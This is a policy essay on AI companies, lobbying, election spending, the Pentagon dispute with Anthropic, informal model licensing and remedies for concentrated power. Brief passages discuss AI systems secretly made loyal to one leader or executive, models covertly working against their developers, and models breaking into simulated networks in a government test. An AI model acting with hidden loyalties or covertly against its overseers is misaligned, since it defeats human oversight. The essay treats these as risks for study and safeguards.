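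The companies often want different things, and the spending figures don't show what each one asked for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company may believe that a stricter rule is necessary and also expect it to hurt competitors more, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule serves the public.

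For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of capture in AI policy, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 specialists. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The specialists worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews are good evidence of how capture might happen, but they can't establish that it had happened.

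In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, argued that AI companies' donations to President Trump's inauguration and other causes had earned them clear "returns" in policy. One possible example is Trump's December 2025 order, which sought to limit state AI laws. Michael Beckel of Issue One, another group concerned with money in politics, told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants."

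Carpenter and Moss's three requirements help to judge whether this was capture. Policy did move towards what many AI companies wanted, and they had openly asked for it. It is less clear whether policy moved away from the public interest, because fifty different sets of state rules have real costs. It is also hard to show that the donations caused the order, since Trump's administration already opposed AI regulation. Six months after the order, the administration restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which a fully captured government would be very unlikely to do. Weak capture is plausible, but Campaign Legal Center hasn't proved it.

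The European Union's AI Act is a similar case. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in some of the act's main obligations. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months.

The official reason for the delay, which was true, was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules, and European governments feared falling behind in AI, so the delay might have happened even if companies hadn't lobbied for it. Employees of technology companies also sit on the committees that write the standards, so the industry can benefit from a delay that its own representatives helped to cause, even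 if none of them intended to.

Companies also draft bills. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The companies' outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

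Offering legislators a draft is ordinary bargaining as long as they can get competent advice from somebody else. The episode shows the risk of judging a proposal by its author's reputation, since Anthropic usually asks for more regulation than its rivals do. It also fits Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, because the company promised changes only after the public had seen the text.

### What did AI money achieve in the midterms?

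Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit connected with Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according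 to Stan.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First and its allies spent between $15 million and $19 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. After his win, Lasher told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

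Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores but did not gain an ally, and nobody can tell whether its money changed the result. The spending might still have influenced politicians who weren't running. In Chamon and Kaplan's theory, an interest group gets most of its influence from the threat to spend. Any state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising. But the other camp spent roughly twice as much to defend Bores, which weakens the threat.

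After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

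Candidates backed by AI money also lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican House incumbent in Colorado, who then lost. But it also spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

Most of these losers were Republicans in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress, so they might have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped some of the winners, but that anger is hard to separate from everything else voters disliked.

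Victories can be just as misleading about a donor's influence. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor can raise its win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. Those winners may still be grateful for the money, so the votes of members of the new Congress will be better evidence of influence than the number of funded candidates who won.

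In October OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. By then some donors had become harder to identify. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The allegation matters because the "Data Center Darline" attack works only if voters can find out who is funding a campaign.

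None of this meets the test for capture, because the money didn't demonstrably change a law or a decision. Two camps used it to seek influence, and their efforts partly offset each other.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department began as a contract negotiation. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it considered Claude unsafe for both.

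So far this was ordinary bargaining, in which a supplier can refuse to sell on certain terms and a customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another company. Bargaining becomes coercion when one side threatens harm well beyond the loss of the deal.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, unless it gave in within three days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

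Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, announcing the decision on social media at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose a different supplier.

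The department had relied on two laws, however, and Anthropic had to challenge the second designation in another court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in military purchasing during a conflict.

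In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in a November article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's supporters have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues that an army can't plan properly if an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei, unlike the government that runs the army, was not elected. People who objected when Musk reportedly cut off Ukrainian troops near Kherson should take this point seriously.

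But Anthropic had much less control over its customer than SpaceX had. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see how the military used Claude, switch it off or enforce the terms technically. It also stated its conditions in advance, whereas the reported Kherson order took effect during a battle. The department could have dealt with its doubts by buying from someone else.

Lin's findings are good evidence of coercion, at least for the broad measures against contractors and other agencies. The appeals court's ruling makes the narrower ban on Claude in military systems harder to classify, since a government may have legitimate reasons to exclude a supplier it doesn't trust.

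Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Competition between AI companies keeps any one of them from dictating to the government, but it also lets the government easily replace a company that refuses to help with surveillance.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

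Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took its two most advanced models off the market and did not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. It said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

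The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime, as did the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An October analysis in Lawfare reached the same conclusion. The administration reportedly settled the details of its "voluntary framework" in August but didn't publish them, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

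The government had a reasonable motive for intervening, because the newest models could help people carry out cyberattacks. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, points out that Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Transformer suspected that the administration intervened less out of fear of the model than to punish a company it had been fighting for months.

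The restrictions on OpenAI count against that explanation, since its president was a major donor to a network that shared much of the administration's view of regulation. But OpenAI was treated more gently than Anthropic. It could negotiate a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. The difference could reflect favouritism, greater danger from Anthropic's models, or lessons the government had learned from its first attempt.

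The pressure was coercive, because companies deciding whether to decline a "voluntary" request had just seen what could happen to their products. But researchers cannot determine whether officials used this pressure to protect the public or to help their allies, because secrecy keeps them from knowing what standard officials applied and whether they applied it equally.

An unwritten licensing system also gives both government and established companies opportunities for abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions in exchange for approval, including changes to what a model will say. AEI, another free-market think tank, expects formal licensing to protect established companies from new competitors, as Stigler found with airlines. A small developer may not be able to afford the lawyers or the delay, and it can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen.

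### Voters, states and courts

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which would restrict construction. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. People objected to the noise, pollution, water use and effect on electricity bills.

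These votes gave local people some power over companies that otherwise had little need to listen to them, because an AI company needs land, electricity and permission to build. But a town can block construction only on its own land. Companies can build elsewhere, perhaps where residents have less say, and a vote on a building doesn't decide what the models inside it may do. The measures are therefore much better evidence of public anger than of public control over AI.

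State governments have more direct authority. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. That July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several of the largest technology companies had favoured such a ban. Trump then tried to discourage state laws with an executive order in December, but an executive order can't repeal them.

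In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill requiring AI companies to be more open. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he criticised AI money during his state Senate campaign and still won in June. One contest in a safe Republican state is limited evidence, but it suggests that a politician can defy both the industry and a president of their own party and still win.

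Courts were the only institution that made the federal government justify its treatment of Anthropic, but they were slow. Six months passed between Trump's ban and Lin's final ruling, although an earlier order had blocked some of the measures. In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue from other customers and could afford to keep fighting. A small contractor that depended on military orders would probably have accepted the department's terms.

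## What could keep power dispersed, and at what cost?

Anthropic could resist the Defense Department because it had other customers, money for lawyers and access to independent courts. Most proposals for keeping power dispersed are meant to put more people and institutions in a similar position. But power taken from companies often goes to the government, and giving AI to more people also gives them its dangerous capabilities.

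### Breaking up companies

Antitrust law began with a political purpose as well as an economic one. Senator John Sherman, who sponsored the American antitrust act of 1890, argued that "if we will not endure a king as a political power", the country should not endure one over production and trade. Breaking up a large firm can make lobbying less worthwhile, because each smaller firm has to share the benefits with its rivals.

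Past break-ups have had mixed results. In 1911 the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies, but its shareholders received shares in all of them, so John D. Rockefeller remained the largest owner and grew richer. In 1984 AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, mergers had put six of them under two firms. The 1935 break-up of the electricity groups lasted longer, partly because the law also limited what they could own afterwards.

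Antitrust cases are slow, too. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. A year later he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

Another option is structural separation, which bars a company from owning two stages of the same business. Under such a rule, Google could not rent computers to Anthropic while developing competing models. But Google designs its chips and models together, so separating them might slow down both. Splitting a model developer would be easier in one way than splitting a railway, because each new company could have a full copy of the model, although this would also double the number of companies it could be stolen from.

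Presidents can also use the threat of an antitrust case for their own purposes. In a conversation recorded in July 1971, Richard Nixon discussed using the threat of such a case to influence the television networks' coverage, and the Justice Department sued the networks the next year. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss FTC members who refuse to bring or drop a case.

### Building up the weaker side

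In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith suggested strengthening the people who deal with a powerful company instead of breaking it up. He called their strength "countervailing power". For example, steelworkers facing huge employers had formed large unions, and grocery chains had grown big enough to bargain with food manufacturers. Where the weaker side couldn't organise alone, Galbraith wanted the government to help, as it did in 1935 by protecting American workers' right to form unions.

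Stigler objected that two powerful bargainers might share the monopoly profit and leave the public no better off. Galbraith conceded that countervailing power works badly when demand is very high, because an employer can agree to a union's wage demand and charge customers more.

Unions can still influence how companies use AI. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use it in scriptwriting. But the studios gave in because they needed the writers. If AI could replace most workers, unions would lose this leverage when their members most needed it.

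The power of courts and legislatures depends less on anyone needing their labour, because the law lets courts strike down orders and legislatures refuse funding. But they need independent advice. Congress created its own budget office in 1974, after Nixon refused to spend money it had approved, so that it could rely less on the president's figures. It had also set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which a new majority closed in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year.

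Forethought recommends a similar approach for AI that is good at political strategy. Developers would normally offer it to the public or, if that were too dangerous, to auditors, every political party and foreign governments. An opposition party could then find the loopholes in a bill about as quickly as the government could write them. But the party would depend on its supplier, which might cut it off under pressure from the president. Using several suppliers, or running a model on parliament's own computers, would reduce that risk.

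### Dividing control over AI systems

Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, which would counter the risk of AI systems loyal to one leader. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The United States already requires at least two people to carry out a nuclear launch, but this rule restrains the crew, not the president. Extra approvals also take time, so an army at war would want exceptions.

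Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the rest. Within each developer, separate teams would control different stages of training. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model to detect any later change. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so auditors would also need to examine the training data and code.

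An army with several suppliers is protected from a disloyal or unreliable company, but it can also more easily replace a company that raises objections, as Anthropic did.

AI systems could also be designed to refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should make AI agents obey the law even when their users order them not to, and that this matters most for agents working for the government. Otherwise, they warn, officials could have "AI henchmen" loyal to them and indifferent to the law.

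This would be a good defence against a plainly illegal coup, but a much weaker one against a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after the government had arrested or driven away many of its opponents. An AI system that obeyed whatever was officially law would have enforced the cabinet's decrees. In the United States, Trump's 2025 order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on federal employees. If the government trained its AI systems to follow the same opinions, they might accept almost anything the president did as lawful. Training them to follow the courts would be safer, but a court may take months to rule.

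### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a new model internally, and many depend as much on the company's own procedures as on the model.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have since worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*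 (2026), but it can make them remove some information.

In its first big investigation, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

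The inspectors also learned that a confidential version of Anthropic's risk report was less certain than the company's public statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August Anthropic had announced, based on the risk report, that the speedup was large but less than a factor of two. The confidential version said it was plausible that the true figure was above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). One of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

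The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much is missing. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full report, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that the committee could read the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

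In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that give them less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has a six-week pilot. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff.

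Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence may prevent some mistakes, but it makes the evaluators less useful to an employee who wants to expose wrongdoing.

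Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The last point is the most serious, because an AI company can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator, while bank supervisors have legal authority. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Money could become another source of dependence. METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion building up such work. The announcement also concedes that there is no settled system for funding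 evaluators.

Giving regulators legal authority wouldn't guarantee that they used it. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She later released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings.

The current inspections also weren't designed to prevent a small group from seizing power. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing what one of its developers intended. Inspectors would have to investigate the executives as well as the model to find it.

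### Agreeing on a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea a week later, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

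Altman and Brockman were mainly concerned with keeping AI under human control, but a limit could also narrow the gap between companies. If the leader was six months ahead and stopped at the limit, its rivals could catch up in about six months. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can overcome it. If so, a limit that came into force after that point would protect the leader's advantage.

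Pachocki suggested setting limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text before its later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 while the models became far more capable, so a small error in measuring perplexity could matter a great deal.

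Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan raised two problems. Each company measures loss on its own private computer code, so their scores aren't comparable. A model can also improve greatly after the first stage of training, which is the stage perplexity measures. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If companies agreed to limit only the first stage, Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. He thinks this may be more dangerous.

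The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, so the major navies competed to build large cruisers, which it restricted much less. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty still prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, so an imperfect limit can be worth having.

Companies will also need a reason not to cheat. If secretly crossing the limit would earn a company $10 billion and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $50 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With a four-in-five chance, it must exceed only $12.5 billion. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. Embedded evaluators could verify compliance, as Kaplan suggested, but somebody else would still have to impose the penalty.

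The government is the obvious candidate to oversee an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, but it may want to exempt its own military projects. Such an agreement might also break antitrust law unless Congress or the Justice Department approved it. Officials would need to check that the companies weren't using safety as an excuse to keep prices high or new firms out.

### Sharing the technology and the money

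When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep using the model even if the developer or a government later objects. Open weights are therefore one of the few remedies that reduce dependence on both. The largest companies still have an advantage because they can run far more copies, and a country that relies on somebody else's open models has no guarantee of getting the next version.

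Public computing could give universities, small firms and government agencies an alternative to renting from the largest companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year. A public computer of this size can support independent research and safety tests, but it can't train a rival to the leading models. A much larger one could, but whoever decided which researchers could use it would have considerable power over them.

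Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a cycle in which AI increases income inequality, the rich gain political influence, and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. They would stop taxing employers more heavily for hiring people than for using machines, strengthen unions, and publicly fund election campaigns. If AI eventually leaves many people without work, they want governments to find other ways to distribute income, without making people look for jobs that don't exist.

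Such payments would keep people from poverty but could make those who rely on them more dependent on the government. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote him out, which people under a dictator couldn't do.

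If citizens owned shares in AI companies, their income would be harder to cancel, but they might still have no control over the companies. Millions of small shareholders seldom vote together, which is how the electricity promoters could control companies while owning so little of them. A public fund could vote as a single large shareholder, but then the government would control those votes.

### What if the technology is dangerous?

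The case for spreading AI widely is weakest where one user can do great harm. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so at that price a criminal could attack a thousand networks for $168,000.

The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. If a developer published the weights of a model this capable, users could remove its safeguards and nobody could recall it.

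The same skills can help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Forethought therefore recommends giving them, under supervision, to people who protect important systems before releasing them more widely. That seems sensible, but it lets whoever chooses the first users hand out a valuable favour. The US government had some of this power in June 2026, when OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted.

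A simple example shows why it may be best to give a dangerous model to a few organisations. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting it leak, and a 10 percent chance of supporting an attempt to seize power. Suppose also that any one of them could block the attempt, and that they decide independently.

| Organisations with the model | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that all support a seizure of power |
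|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 63% | Almost zero |

Going from one organisation to three makes a seizure of power a hundred times less likely and a leak about three times as likely. Adding another 97 does little more to prevent a seizure of power, but makes a leak more likely than not. The benefit depends on the organisations being independent. For example, three companies that all obey the same president provide little more protection against that president than one.

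Some people would prefer a single, heavily guarded AI project. It would have fewer buildings and employees to protect, and it wouldn't need to hurry to beat domestic competitors. But even a heavily guarded project can leak secrets, as the Manhattan Project did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. And anyone who took over the single AI project would control all of the country's best AI.

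Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that several democracies could run such a project together, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, and the arrangement would expire after some years unless the members renegotiated it. The model for this is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States initially held a majority of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 percent. An AI project might be harder to renegotiate, because the country that housed the computers could refuse to share them. Countries outside the project might also try to steal the model or attack the computers.

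### Who gains when a company loses power?

Some remedies help against a dominant company but make a dominant government stronger, while others do the reverse.

| Remedy | Against a dominant company | Against a dominant government |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Helps, if enforcement is impartial | Can backfire, because officials can threaten companies that oppose them |
| Several military suppliers | Helps | Mixed: guards against hidden loyalties, but makes it easy to replace a supplier that refuses |
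| Strong AI for parliament and opposition parties | Helps them write better rules | Helps |
| Law-following AI | Helps against illegal orders | Helps until the ruler controls the law |
| Embedded evaluators | Helps as far as the company allows | Does little unless they can also inspect government projects |
| Limits on capability | Helps rivals catch up | Does little if military projects are exempt |
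| Open weights | Helps | Helps, because a government can't easily withdraw the model |
| Public computing | Helps | Can backfire if officials favour their supporters |

Large companies can restrain a government, as Anthropic did by going to court. Breaking them into small firms might leave nobody able to afford a lawsuit like that. Leaving them intact is also risky, because a company rich enough to defy a president can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

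Weakening the government in every area wouldn't solve the problem, because a state that couldn't inspect AI companies, tax them or enforce limits on them would leave its citizens dependent on the companies' goodwill. Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor requires both a capable state and a society able to control it. A government that hires more AI experts would therefore also need a parliament with experts of its own, and judges who can see the evidence.
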